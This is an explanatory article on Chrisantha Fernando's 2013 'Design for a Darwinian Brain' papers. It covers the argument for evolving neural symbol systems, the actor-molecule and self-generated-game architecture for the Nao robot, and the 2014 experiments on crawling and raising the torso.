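# Chrisantha Fernando's "Design for a Darwinian Brain" papers

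## Why Fernando argued that thought needs evolving symbols

"Design for a Darwinian Brain" is a pair of 2013 papers on how a brain or a robot might keep producing new ideas and behaviour indefinitely. Both come from Living Machines, a conference on biomimetic and biohybrid systems held in London that summer. Chrisantha Fernando, of the Department of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science at Queen Mary University of London, wrote Part 1 alone, covering the philosophy and neuroscience. Vera Vasas and Alexander Churchill joined him for Part 2, which describes an architecture for a robot.

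Fernando (2013) makes two claims in Part 1 of *Design for a Darwinian Brain*. The first is that open-ended thought needs a physical symbol system, which is a system of tokens that can be assigned a meaning and that explicit rules combine and transform by their form alone. The second is that the brain has to find good symbol structures by something like natural selection, copying what it has with small changes and keeping what works, because there are far too many possible structures to try them all. This second claim grew out of an older dispute over whether the brain is Darwinian. Part 1 reports no experiment of its own.

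### Neural Darwinism and the missing copies

In 1987 the biologist Gerald Edelman published *Neural Darwinism*, a theory of how selection shapes the brain during a lifetime. The brain starts with a large stock of neuronal groups, sets of tightly connected cells that tend to fire together. When some groups respond better than others to a given stimulus, their synapses strengthen and those of the rest weaken. In a later review, also titled *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) wrote that variation and selection within neural populations play key roles in both the development and the working of the brain.

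Francis Crick, who had moved from molecular biology to neuroscience, reviewed the book in 1989 and could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and what happens in a developing brain. One could call the strengthening of a synapse "selection", he granted, but then almost every theory of neural networks is a theory of selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod read the same book and came to the opposite view. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, went back over the dispute and traced it to two different meanings of the word "selection". They used an equation by George Price to separate them:

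w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of some trait in item i, wᵢ is that item's fitness, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures how the trait varies with fitness. The last term measures changes in the trait itself from one round to the next, such as those caused by mutation.

Suppose a brain has four neuronal groups of equal strength. Two of them respond to a certain shape (z = 1) and two do not (z = 0), so the average is 0.5. Reward then triples the strength of the two that respond (w = 3) and leaves the others unchanged (w = 1). Average fitness is 2, the covariance between w and z is 0.5, and the average trait, weighted by strength, rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The calculation would be the same for four mice if w were each mouse's number of offspring. But no group in this brain has copied anything, and the brain still has the same four groups. Price wanted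 his equation to be this general. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) recounts how he extended it from genetics to evolutionary change of every kind, and he told a friend that it describes choosing a radio station by turning a dial as readily as it describes biological evolution.

So Edelman's groups undergo selection in Price's sense. Fernando and colleagues then applied the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution, which is an entity that multiplies, passes on its traits, and varies in ways that affect its success. Fire does not qualify because it has no heredity, and a mule does not because it does not multiply. Neuronal groups do not multiply either, so Fernando and colleagues concluded that "neural Darwinism" is a misnomer. Crick had complained of a bad analogy without putting the point in terms of units of evolution, although they read him as moving toward that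 argument.

The 2012 paper includes a test of whether copying matters in practice. A simulated robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under very variable lighting. A perfect controller scored 1.0 and a random one averaged about 0.02. Every search method got 8 million evaluations. One method used a population of hill-climbers, programs that make a small change and mostly keep it only if the score improves, and gave extra evaluations to the better climbers. This method, which had selection but no copying, averaged 0.382, while the same algorithm with copying added scored 1.00 on every run.

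This is a strong result for one problem, which the authors chose because it is difficult, with noisy scores and good solutions that are rare and far apart. They note that on smoother problems a hill-climber that restarts at random may do as well or better, and that nobody has fully explained why populations that copy win when they do. They also reject the stronger claim that search without copying is no better than random search, since it can adapt, though less well on problems like this one.

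Neurons do not divide, so copying in the brain needs another mechanism. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, had proposed one that copies the connections between neurons. It relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and to weaken when the order is reversed. One layer of neurons projects point by point onto a second layer. Random stimulation makes the first layer fire, its internal connections affect when its neurons fire, and plasticity in the second layer uses that timing to reproduce the connections. In simulation, the mechanism made an error-free copy of a 50-neuron chain whose strong links were well separated. Copies of small circuits were less accurate. When neuron A drove B and B drove C, the copy tended to gain a false direct link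 from A to C, so the researchers had to add neurons that correct such mistakes. They could then evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a target wiring.

They called the idea the neuronal replicator hypothesis and presented the model as a way to explore it, without claiming to have confirmed it. Four years later, Fernando and colleagues still wrote that "for the time being we do not know" whether units of evolution exist in the brain. Later work, under the name Darwinian neurodynamics, assesses Edelman's theory the same way. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021) places it halfway between hill-climbing and a true evolutionary search.

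### Thought compared with chemistry

Part 1 asks what kind of thing would be worth copying. It takes its answer from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), which attacks the view that networks of simple connected units can explain the mind without symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought has a structure that such networks do not supply at the level of cognition. They left open the possibility that a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, and Fernando's argument depends on that possibility.

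Fernando's argument relies on three properties of thought. Thought is productive, because a person can form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. It is systematic, because a person who can form some thoughts can also form related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Thought is also compositional, because each part makes roughly the same contribution to every thought it appears in.

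Fernando explains this through chemistry, which he says helped him understand what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. A small set of atom types yields an unlimited number of molecules. Valence and charge act as a syntax that determines which atoms can join. A molecule's "meaning" is how it reacts, which depends on its parts, as when a side-group changes the reactivity of a benzene ring. Chemists don't learn reactions by rote, just as speakers don't learn a language from a phrasebook. Hydrogen behaves similarly in most of the molecules that contain it.

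Fernando also uses the comparison with chemistry to counter the common view that symbol systems are slow, serial and brittle. Chemical reactions run in parallel, and temperature affects them even though no molecule encodes it. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, the structure of the molecules determines which reactions can occur, while the resulting oscillation is a continuous process in the mixture as a whole. A brain could likewise be symbolic at one level and continuous at another.

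None of this is evidence that the brain is such a system. Chemists came to believe in atoms because of measurements, such as Proust's finding that compounds break down into fixed proportions and Dalton's finding that elements combine in small whole-number ratios. Fernando offers an experiment on infants by the psychologist Gary Marcus as the equivalent for thought.

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues familiarised babies with three-word "sentences" of nonsense syllables, which followed an ABA pattern for some babies and an ABB pattern for others. The babies then heard 12 test sentences made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", half of them following the familiar pattern. Of the 16 infants, 15 preferred the sentences with the unfamiliar pattern. Since every test word was new, the babies could not have relied on memories of particular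 syllables. Marcus concluded that they had extracted a rule with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", and argued that the designers of networks that reproduce the result had built the rule in. He objected more generally that when a typical network learns a regularity in one part of its representation, the regularity does not carry over to another part.

The experiment is good evidence that infants generalise beyond the sounds they have heard. Fernando needs two more steps, from generalisation to symbols and from symbols to open-ended thought, and he supports both with argument rather than experiment. He claims that only open-ended, generative thinking requires symbols, and he is persuaded by research suggesting that only humans are capable of it. A network that predicts where a finger will be after a motor command, for example, works well without any of the three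 properties.

### Hidden causes, options and the size of the space

Fernando bases his argument for evolution on robotics. In 2013, most groups working on open-ended robots had them learn predictive models of the world. A robot records triplets (the state it was in, the movement it made, the state that followed) and joins them into a map it can use for planning. He sees no need for symbols here, at least while the robot has few sensors and motors, because experience supplies the right answer for each triplet.

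The robot has a harder problem when it cannot observe the cause of an event. If a door opens only sometimes, the robot has to suppose a hidden cause, and the data do not determine which one. The number of possible hypotheses multiplies with each condition the robot might combine. The number of possible action sequences also multiplies with each step, so ten basic movements give 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten.

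Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, already had a partial remedy called options. An option is a chunk of behaviour with a state in which it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a state in which it stops. Options can contain other options. A robot that has "go to the door" as a single option can plan a long trip in a few choices. Fernando calls the framework an admirable first step because options are compositional and systematic. But he criticises the fact that researchers usually design them by hand, and says that no model searched for new ones by random variation. In Part 2, he tries to fill that gap with option-like structures that evolve together with the rules that score them.

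The space is too large to search exhaustively, but that alone does not favour evolution over other methods of sampling it. To make the case for evolution, Part 1 relies on a similarity between evolution and thought. Fernando writes that natural selection is blind but not stupid, because populations can come to produce the kinds of mutations that were beneficial in the past. Thought, in turn, is less orderly than people usually assume. His example is the nine-dot puzzle, which asks people to cross a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Judging by introspection, people seem to come up with several attempts, score them by something like the number of dots covered, and vary the better ones until they get stuck or suddenly see the answer. This description is suggestive, but introspection is poor evidence about mechanism, and Fernando himself uses the example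 to raise open questions, such as how many candidate solutions the brain holds at once.

### Symbols made of spikes

Part 1 gives two ways neurons might carry symbols. The first uses patterns of connection, as Part 2 does when it treats processing modules as atoms. The second uses patterns of activity. Part 1 explains this one in some detail, and it comes from Fernando (2011), *Symbol manipulation and rule learning in spiking neuronal networks*.

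A token in this scheme is a set of spikes with particular timings across several neurons. The brain can read a token by using the different times that signals take to travel down different axons, a principle that Eugene Izhikevich set out in *Polychronization* (2006). Suppose three neurons connect, with delays of 9, 5 and 1 milliseconds, to a detector that fires only when their spikes arrive together. If the neurons fire at the same time, their spikes arrive at different times and the detector does not fire. If they fire at 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds respectively, all three spikes arrive at 9 milliseconds and the detector fires.

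Patterns travel along chains of neurons. A chain works like a register in a computer, and a sequence of patterns on one chain is a composite symbol, the counterpart of a molecule. A detector attached to a chain can also write to it. When the detector fires, it sends its own pattern back into the chain slightly ahead of the original. The new pattern makes the chain's neurons fire first, and they cannot fire again for a moment, so the original pattern dies out and the new one travels on. In this way the detector carries out a rewrite rule, replacing one pattern with another.

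That rule applies wherever X turns up. To make it depend on context, Fernando adds inhibition. Let the pattern at 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds be X, and let a standing inhibition keep the X-detector silent. A gating neuron, tuned to a different pattern T, can lift the inhibition. Now send T and then X down the chain:

1. T reaches the gating neuron, which fires and releases the X-detector.
2. X arrives, its three spikes reach the detector together, and the detector fires.
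3. The detector's output enters the chain as Y, just before X would have passed.
4. The neurons that have fired for Y cannot yet fire for X. The chain now carries T and Y.

Without T, the detector stays inhibited and X passes unchanged. If T is present but another pattern replaces X, the detector is no longer inhibited, but it doesn't fire because the pattern doesn't match. The detour through the detector must be quicker than the chain's own connections, and the gate must stay open until X arrives, but Part 1 gives no figures for either timing. A set of such rules, applied with some randomness to a starting symbol, generates a grammar whose sentences are trains of spikes.

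Others, including Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith in *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons* (2010), had already built symbols out of spiking neurons. Fernando added a way for the rules that rewrite symbols to evolve. One detector neuron receives the inputs and outputs of another, and spike-timing plasticity adjusts it until it performs roughly the same rewrite. Copying errors serve as mutations, and selection can then act on a population of rules. But the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection cannot preserve improvements when molecules copy themselves too inaccurately, and Fernando expects a similar limit in real neural tissue, where spike timing is noisy.

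### What the reviewers asked and what changed

On 30 April 2013, Fernando posted the conference's reviews of Part 1 and his answers to them on his blog, under the title *Peer Review of Design for a Darwinian Brain Part 1*. Comparing these with the March 2013 draft and the published text shows which objections led to changes.

One reviewer liked the proposal but could not tell what was new in it. Fernando replied that the new idea was a symbol system whose atoms are neuronal modules, and whose connections evolve as modules duplicate and diverge across the cortex. This answer is clearer than anything in the paper. He also wrote that a diagram now showed this, but the published Part 1 refers to no diagram. The same reviewer asked him to cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had framed the physical symbol system hypothesis, in the opening paragraph, but he did not cite them there.

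The reviewer also objected to the statement that the cell's genetic machinery "is a physical symbol system", writing that we can describe it that way but the description is ours. If cells really are symbol systems, then nature has built at least one and may have built another in the brain, but if the label is only a convenient description, the chemistry helps explain the idea without supporting it. Fernando answered "Done", and the published introduction says that biochemical systems "can be interpreted as" symbol systems, but a page later the paper again calls it a "fact" that molecules are physical symbol systems. He said that he had also removed the dogmatic passages, yet the new abstract calls the state of computational neuroscience a "woeful situation", a phrase that was not in the draft.

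The most probing request was that Fernando address two models that handle complex tasks without explicit symbols. Rougier and colleagues (2005) had simulated the prefrontal cortex on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Fernando replied by citing their supplementary material, where they say that the model was never asked to perform entirely new tasks and that its search method was simple. This shows that the model is not an example of open-ended thought, but not that symbols are the solution, since Rougier and colleagues called only for neural mechanisms that search better. The blog also quotes their remark that people cannot perform entirely new tasks without training either. The published paper omits that remark, which makes the contrast between model and human look sharper than Rougier and colleagues made it.

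Jun Tani and Stefano Nolfi (1999) had built a two-level network in which low-level modules compete to predict what a robot will sense, and a higher level predicts which module will be in charge. Fernando objects that the number of possible higher-level models explodes as the system grows, that the network cannot construct new modules, and that prediction error is a poor guide because trivial things are the easiest to predict. These are reasonable doubts about scale, but he tested none of them, and the shortcomings of two models don't show that every network without explicit symbols would fail.

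In a late report, one reviewer asked for more mechanism and less philosophy. The reviewer thought that an experiment by Marcus hardly made a compelling case that cognition needs symbols, and Fernando responded by citing Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* and Fodor and Pylyshyn's original paper. The reviewer also objected to a sentence in the draft saying that the details of rule copying were beyond its scope, since a paper with "design" in its title could surely include some. Fernando replied, "Details provided", but the published version keeps the sentence and refers the reader to the 2011 paper for the details.

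## How the proposed architecture works

Part 2 turns the idea of a symbol system built from modules into a design for a robot. In its abstract, Fernando, Vasas and Churchill claim two novelties. One is an evolvable language for behaviour that has the three properties of a symbol system. The other is "a proper definition of the fitness of self-generated games", where a game is a scoring rule the robot creates for itself. They add that part of the architecture already runs on a humanoid robot. This was the Nao, a small robot made by the French company Aldebaran. Fernando blogged publicly while programming it, and his posts from January to July 2013 give the working details.

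### Atoms and molecules

The basic unit is the atom, a processing module with inputs and outputs. One atom might read a joint angle, another might calculate the distance between two points, and a third might send commands to the arm. An atom can also contain a whole learning algorithm, so it may do far more than a unit in an ordinary neural network. A group of connected atoms that produces a behaviour is called an actor molecule.

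The design began with options, the chunks of behaviour that Part 1 praised and criticised. In *Action grammar* (27 January 2013), Fernando proposed units that call other units, one after another or at the same time. If A calls B and B calls C, the robot's score goes to the whole chain ABC. B and C also belong to a second chain, DBC, so they benefit when that chain does well too. A fragment that is useful in many behaviours therefore gets credit from all of them.

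A month later he posted a first version of the program under the title *In middle of programming the symbolic actor architecture* (2013). Atoms communicate through the Nao's shared memory. Each atom records there whether it is on or off, and other atoms read this record to decide whether to switch on themselves. A trial runs as follows:

1. The robot returns to a resting posture.
2. The program finds the atoms whose sensory conditions match the current readings.
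3. It picks the matching atom that it has tested least and switches off all the others.
4. For 50 steps, the active atoms run and can switch on further atoms.
5. The program switches everything off and clears the memory.

In this version nobody has to draw the molecule in advance, since it consists of whichever atoms switch one another on during the trial.

Movements such as crawling also need timing. Vasas suggested a motor atom with a timer, which Fernando described in *evolving crawling* (2013). When a sensor atom activates it, the motor atom sends its command and activates the next motor atom, which waits for a set delay before acting. If motor atom A activates motor atom B and B activates A again, A's timer restarts and the robot repeats the movement. A motor atom can also be set to act only when a sensor reading falls within some range, so the scheme can produce both fixed routines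 and movements that respond to the world.

### A reach from camera to score

Fernando's clearest example is in *Action Molecule for Visual Reaching* (2013), from 17 February. He wanted to find out whether the language could express real behaviour by writing out, by hand, things that a baby named Frida did. She had mastered reaching for objects she could see by the age of four months. His molecule for this has three atoms:

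- Atom O takes the camera image and outputs the coordinates of the objects in it.
- Atom A takes two sets of coordinates, such as those of the hand and a toy, and outputs the distance between them.
- Atom B takes this distance and outputs a list of numbers, which an optional fourth atom turns into commands for the arm.

A game atom then scores the reach. It adds up the distances while the molecule is active and takes the inverse of the total, so the score is high when the hand gets close quickly.

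Suppose, for illustration, that the toy starts 50 cm from the hand and the trial lasts five steps. If the arm never moves, the distances add up to 250 and the score is 1/250, or 0.004. If the hand gets 10 cm closer at each step, the distances are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, for a total of 150 and a score of about 0.0067. But a molecule that switched itself off after the first step would total only 50 and score 0.02, higher than either. A fixed trial length would prevent this if the game kept adding distances until the end of the trial.

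The distance alone doesn't determine which way atom B should move the arm, so B has to search by trial and error. For a related task, turning the head to centre an object in view, Fernando proposed putting an existing search algorithm inside the atom. The algorithm tries a batch of movements and then samples more heavily around the ones that worked best. The architecture thus has two kinds of search, one that adjusts a movement inside an atom and another that looks for better molecules.

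Dividing molecules into atoms makes the parts reusable. Any molecule that needs a distance can use atom A, and changing the distance function creates a new game, such as moving the object and the hand together. Fernando also sketched a molecule for gripping an object and putting it in the mouth. He assumed the robot had already learned to bring its hand to its mouth from any position, but he had not decided what would drive it to learn this.

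### Copying and changing molecules

In the February note, when a molecule succeeds, its first atom becomes more likely to start up again and the links between its atoms strengthen. Neither change copies the molecule, and copying is what Fernando had found missing from Edelman's theory. Vasas's proposal for crawling comes closer to Fernando's standard because the molecule "replicates as a unit" and its copies can mutate.

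Useful mutations were hard to get. On 28 March, the day the drafts went online, Fernando described the problem in *Design for a Darwinian Brain Part 1 and Part 2 + Video* (2013). His molecule at the time had a sensor atom, a hill-climbing atom and a motor atom. The hill-climbing atom adjusted the joints specified by the motor atom to reduce the readings specified by the sensor atom. Mutation changed these specifications one at a time. But a molecule that reads the right ankle and moves the fingers of the right hand can do nothing useful, and changing only the sensors or only the joints seldom produces a working pair.

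To fix this, Fernando let each molecule use ten sensors and ten motors. Assuming that the robot has 26 joints and that each joint's sensor responds only to its own motor, a random sensor and a random motor belong to the same joint one time in 26, while ten random sensors and ten random motors share at least one joint more than 99% of the time. This gives evolution something to improve from the start, although the molecule also carries many connections that do nothing.

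This molecule could only settle into a fixed posture. Part 2 describes another that reacts to resistance. Fernando had planned to program it next, but in the same post he set it aside for something simpler and turned to crawling.

The harder operations, changing a molecule's structure and combining parts of different molecules, were still largely unfinished in July. In *Darwinian Neurodynamics (3)* (2013), Fernando listed several remaining tasks: adding and removing links, changing which sensors and motors an atom uses, and exchanging molecules between controllers. He hoped to learn from NEAT, a method for evolving the structure of neural networks that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002.

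To mix two networks of different shapes, a program has to tell which parts correspond. NEAT solves this by giving every new connection a number when it first appears. Two networks that carry the same number inherited that connection from a common ancestor, so the program can line them up before mixing them. Fernando's design had no obvious place for such numbers, because each atom stored its own links and the links were not separate genes. He wanted to keep the links in the atoms because he thought the connections in a true symbol system should follow from the structure of the atoms, as they do in chemistry.

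In the July post, Fernando describes a second problem that his system had and that NEAT addresses. A new part usually makes a network worse until evolution has tuned it, and selection may remove it before then. NEAT groups similar networks so that those with new structures compete mainly with networks like themselves. Fernando considered doing the same. He also considered making additions harmless at first, for example by inserting an atom that passes its input unchanged from a sensor to a motor, and leaving later mutations to give it a function.

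### Games and their fitness

Actor molecules make up one population and games make up another. Games also copy themselves with variation, so they need their own fitness measure. Fernando's February note on reaching defines a game's fitness as the variance in the scores of the actors that play it. He already presents this definition as settled, with the words "as always", about six weeks before he and his co-authors posted Part 2.

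The architecture uses variance because selection can act only when some actors play a game better than others. There are no such differences if every actor fails the game or has mastered it. As the actors improve and become alike, the variance shrinks and the game loses its fitness, which leaves room for new games. The robot should therefore move on from games that are too easy without anyone planning the sequence.

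The definition can be tested on four actors that leave offspring in proportion to their scores. This example does not come from the paper, and it leaves out mutation.

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Expected mean of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10, fully inherited | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10, pure noise | 5 | 25 | 5 |

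In the first two rows, selection works as Fernando intended. When the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the best actor leaves four times as many offspring as the worst, and the mean score rises to 6. The last two rows have the same scores as each other but differ in why some actors scored 10. If those actors have a skill they can pass on, the next generation all score 10. If they were just lucky, their offspring do no better than anyone else's, and the mean stays at 5.

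Price's equation shows why selection achieves nothing in the noisy game. If the trait z is the score itself, the covariance between fitness and trait is the variance in scores, 25. The equation's other term is the fitness-weighted average change from parent to offspring. A parent that scored 10 has offspring that average 5, and this term comes to −25, which cancels the first.

The biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection includes this condition. It states that an organism's fitness increases at a rate "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". Fisher measured fitness as a rate of growth, but the scores here are numbers of offspring, so the mean score rises each generation by the heritable part of the variance divided by the mean. In the game with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, it rises by 5/5 = 1 if the differences are fully heritable. In the game with a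 variance of 25, it would rise by the same amount if only a fifth of the variance were heritable, and would not rise if none of it were.

Part 2 cites Fisher's 1930 book, and the February note quotes his sentence in full. But when Fernando restates it for ideas, he writes that their fitness increases at a rate equal to "the variance in fitness", omitting the word "genetic". Taken literally, Fernando's definition makes the game of pure noise five times as fit as the game with steady differences. Selecting games this way could fill the population with games of chance, such as ones that depend on how the robot happens to fall.

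Testing each actor several times would reveal much of the noise, but it would require more trials on a slow and fragile robot. It also would not be enough by itself, because an actor might score 10 every time and still have poor offspring if most mutations break it, as they did in the three-atom molecule. The heritable share of the variance depends on how molecules mutate, so the fitness of games depends on the behaviour language as well as on the scores.

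Variance has two other weaknesses as a measure of interest. First, it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, even though the actors improve in the same proportion as before, so a game could become fitter just by awarding more points unless the program rescaled the scores. Second, four actors all stuck at a score of 3 have zero variance, so the game would look finished even if they had hardly begun and one lucky mutation would let them improve.

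Games can also conflict. In *Game Evolution* (April 2013), Fernando considered one game that rewards a high accelerometer reading and another that rewards a low one. An actor that is good at one must be bad at the other, so selecting a single population on both hinders progress on each. He proposed giving each game its own group of actors.

Fernando's plans from the same month, *Game ideas + Bilateral copying of functions in the brain?* (2013), call for ten hand-designed games, including rolling over, as the critical first step before any co-evolution of games and actors. So the second population, made up of self-generated games, was still mainly a proposal when the paper went to the conference.

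### Other systems of the time

Part 2 cites several other groups that were working on machines that learn without a fixed list of tasks. The Multilevel Darwinist Brain is the closest in name. Bellas and Duro's *Multilevel Darwinist Brain in Robots* presented it as a mechanism, based on Darwinist theories, that lets a robot adapt to its environment and its motivations. The mechanism evolves models during the robot's lifetime, including models of how the world responds to actions, and uses them to decide what to do. Fernando's design applies selection to the behaviours themselves and to the games that score them.

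His definition of a good game is closer to work by Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson, who in 2005 published a method for identifying an unknown system by evolving models and tests together. The method selects models that best explain the data so far and tests on which those models disagree, because a test on which every model predicts the same result can't show which model is wrong. If two models both predict 5 for one test but predict 2 and 9 for another, the method favors the second test.

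Disagreement among models serves the same purpose here as variance among actors does for Fernando, but its use is better justified. A model normally gives the same prediction each time, so disagreement reflects a real difference between models, and the experiment then shows which prediction was closer. A game has no such outside answer. Fernando knew that large disagreement can also be a bad sign. In *request to readers* (2013), he pointed to another 2005 paper on co-evolving tests, which discards tests on which the models disagree too much, and he took this as a way to remove games that are far too hard.

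Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Adrien Baranes and their colleagues took another approach, known as learning progress. Their robots favour activities in which their predictions are improving fastest, and later versions choose goals they are getting better at reaching. Suppose a robot's prediction error for a rolling ball falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while its error for a flickering screen stays at 0.9. The robot should attend to the ball, because the screen is hard to predict but there is nothing to learn from it.

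Learning progress handles noise better than variance does, because random scores vary without improving over time. However, it needs a history of attempts, whereas variance can be calculated from a single round of play. Part 1's objection that there are too many trivial things to predict also applies to learning progress, at least until the robot has mastered them. By July, Fernando was nevertheless moving towards learning progress. *Darwinian Neurodynamics (3)* returned to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress, which rates a game as better if the robot keeps finding shorter descriptions of its sensory data.

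Schmidhuber's group had also built PowerPlay. Fernando discovered it on the day the drafts went online and wrote that he would see "if they've got what we've got". To expand its repertoire without forgetting earlier skills, PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a change to its problem-solving program. It accepts the pair only if the changed program solves the new task, which the old one could not, and still solves every earlier task.

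Fernando made two criticisms of PowerPlay in July 2013. He saw no demonstration that the tasks it invented were interesting. A network might sort pictures by a single pixel in the corner, then invent endless tasks of the same sort. He also thought it was a mistake to require one solver to keep every skill, since learning French shouldn't depend on being able to ride a unicycle. The second criticism is a good argument for separate molecules, but PowerPlay's rule did protect old skills. Fernando also acknowledged that his own system did not yet have multiple tasks.

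The first criticism also applies to Fernando's own design. Actors can differ in how well they play a pointless game and can get better at it, so selecting games for variance or progress doesn't exclude pointless ones. Fernando liked PowerPlay's way of defining a goal as an internal state of a network, and he sketched a version for his own games that selected the goals on which the actors were making progress. He expected trivial goals to evolve there too, and thought the games would need another constraint to prevent this.

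## What the robot experiments found in 2013 and 2014

In the abstract of Part 2, Fernando, Vasas and Churchill give no results from the Nao and say only that interesting games "are expected to evolve". Fernando's 2013 notes, written during the trials, and a 2014 conference paper contain more detail on what the Nao did.

### First trials on the Nao

Fernando first evolved postures. *Design for a Darwinian Brain Part 1 and Part 2 + Video* describes how he evolved 50 of the molecules, with ten sensors and ten motors, on a game that rewarded a large sum of joint angles. Each entry in a molecule's lists of sensors and motors had a 10% chance of mutating. After a few generations he saw "some improvement in fitness", though he could not tell from the video which pairings of sensors and motors had evolved.

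Fernando then tried crawling, using the chains of timed motor atoms that Vasas had suggested. He planned to score each trial by the distance between the robot's centre of gravity at the start and at the end. He programmed a first version, but his spring notes don't describe a robot crawling. His remaining tasks included a larger population, a decent fitness function and some visibly adaptive behaviour.

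By 15 April Fernando had turned to the accelerometer in the robot's chest. *Result on Game 1* (2013) describes a game scored by adding up the vertical accelerometer reading over ten cycles. Fernando expected a robot to maximise the score by standing on its head. A population of 30 molecules went through 1,000 evaluations in two hours. In another accelerometer run of 2013, the robot raised its reading by pushing off with one foot. Fernando blamed the lack of more elaborate behaviour on the dull way his atoms encoded postures.

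### Evolving a bag of networks

The group published its experiments a year later in *A Cognitive Architecture made of a Bag of Networks*, by Churchill, Vasas and colleagues. Fernando was the last author, and Goren Gordon of the MIT Media Lab had joined the original three. They wanted a robot that could accumulate skills over several tasks and recombine them, as infants seem to do.

In the robot experiments, selection acted on compartments instead of single molecules. A compartment is a bag of networks that need not connect to one another and that all run on the robot at the same time. One network might swing the legs while another moves an arm. The whole compartment gets one score per trial. A network that does nothing useful is still copied along with the rest, so a later mutation can make it useful.

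Activity in each network starts at a sensor atom and spreads to other atoms after set delays. Besides learning algorithms, such as one that sorts sensor readings into clusters, the atoms include simple linear transformations of their inputs. Several kinds of mutation can change a compartment:

- Constructors build new networks, for instance a sensor atom, a linear transformation and a motor atom in a row.
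- Connection operators add or delete a link. If a deletion cuts a network in two, both pieces stay in the compartment.
- Duplication copies an atom, either alongside the original with the same inputs and outputs, or directly downstream of it.
- Deletion removes an atom together with its links.
- Internal mutations alter an atom's settings, such as the motors it drives, but never its type.
- Crossover exchanges parts between networks, in one version only where the parts have matching structures.

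This covers most of what Fernando had listed as unfinished in July 2013. Churchill and colleagues deliberately kept each atom's type fixed because they expected that, with fewer possible mutations, a larger share would be useful. They did not restrict links in this way, so any type of atom could connect to any other, and they thought future work would have to change this.

Selection works by binary tournament. The program picks two compartments from a population of 20 to 100, runs each in turn on the robot, and compares their scores. A copy of the winner, altered by mutation and recombination, then overwrites the loser. The original winner stays in the population unchanged, so a bad mutation in the copy doesn't destroy it. A compartment that won by luck must win again the next time the program picks it to avoid being overwritten. The process continues "until the behaviour is interesting,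 or the robot breaks or overheats".

Compartments therefore meet the standard that Fernando had applied to Edelman's neuronal groups.

### Rocking across the floor

In the simplest task, the robot had to travel as far as possible in five seconds, starting on its back. Churchill and colleagues ran this task in a simulator and seeded the population with a hand-designed molecule. The molecule had one sensor atom, which served only as a trigger, and two motor atoms that drove the same hip and shoulder joints in opposite directions, so the robot rocked from the beginning.

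In the first run, only the joint angles and the timing could mutate. Evolution lasted 250 generations, each with ten tournaments (20 evaluations), for a total of 5,000 evaluations. The best distance rose from about 0.3 metres to nearly 0.4 after 100 generations and nearly 0.5 after 120. The robot still rocked, but it lifted its legs higher and later moved them faster. Churchill and colleagues thought evolution had reached a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though better ones may exist.

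They then restarted from the same molecule and let evolution change which motors it used. This run matched the earlier result after only 70 generations and had passed it by about generation 100, when the robot was stretching out its left leg and dragging itself sideways. By generation 200, it was also using its right leg, which produced a kind of stepping.

Progress was faster even though the extra freedom made the search space larger. A plausible reason is that choosing the joints by hand had limited what timing and angles could achieve. But each kind was run only once, and two runs with identical settings could differ by 30 generations by chance. A video shows controllers from this task on the physical Nao as well, but there are no measured distances for it.

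### Raising the torso

For the headstand task, Churchill and colleagues returned to the accelerometer game and switched on all the mutation operators. They ran 3,000 tournaments, or 6,000 evaluations, with trials of 150 time steps. Scores jumped during the first 50 generations, apart from a sudden drop after generation 32, and then climbed slowly. The drop occurred because the robot had come to rest on its side and could not get back to its starting position. For six generations, selection favoured whatever worked from there.

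The best compartment did not produce a headstand. It folded the legs far back under the body and arched the torso towards the vertical. It contained three separate active networks, labelled A, B and C, along with a few atoms that did nothing. Churchill and colleagues tested the networks alone and in combination:

| Active networks | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 575 |
| B | 459 |
| C | 272 |
| A and B | 772 |
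| A and C | 634 |
| B and C | 590 |
| A, B and C | 807 |
| A, B and C, with the vertical accelerometer swapped for another axis | 467 |

They concluded that the networks interact, since all three together did much better than any one alone. But the table suggests that most of the benefit of combining A and B is additive, with little sign that either makes the other more effective. C hardly moves the robot when it runs by itself, so its score of 272 is probably close to that of a motionless robot. A alone scores 303 more than C, and B alone scores 187 more. If these gains simply added up, A and B together would score 762, and they actually scored 772.

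C is better evidence of interaction. It does almost nothing alone, but it adds 131 points to B, 59 to A and 35 to A and B together. It seems to help only once another network has moved the body into a position where C's small movements raise the score. Selection on single networks would have discarded C, so it could have survived only if the compartment was scored as a whole. This reading depends on the guess about what a motionless robot would score, which the paper does not report.

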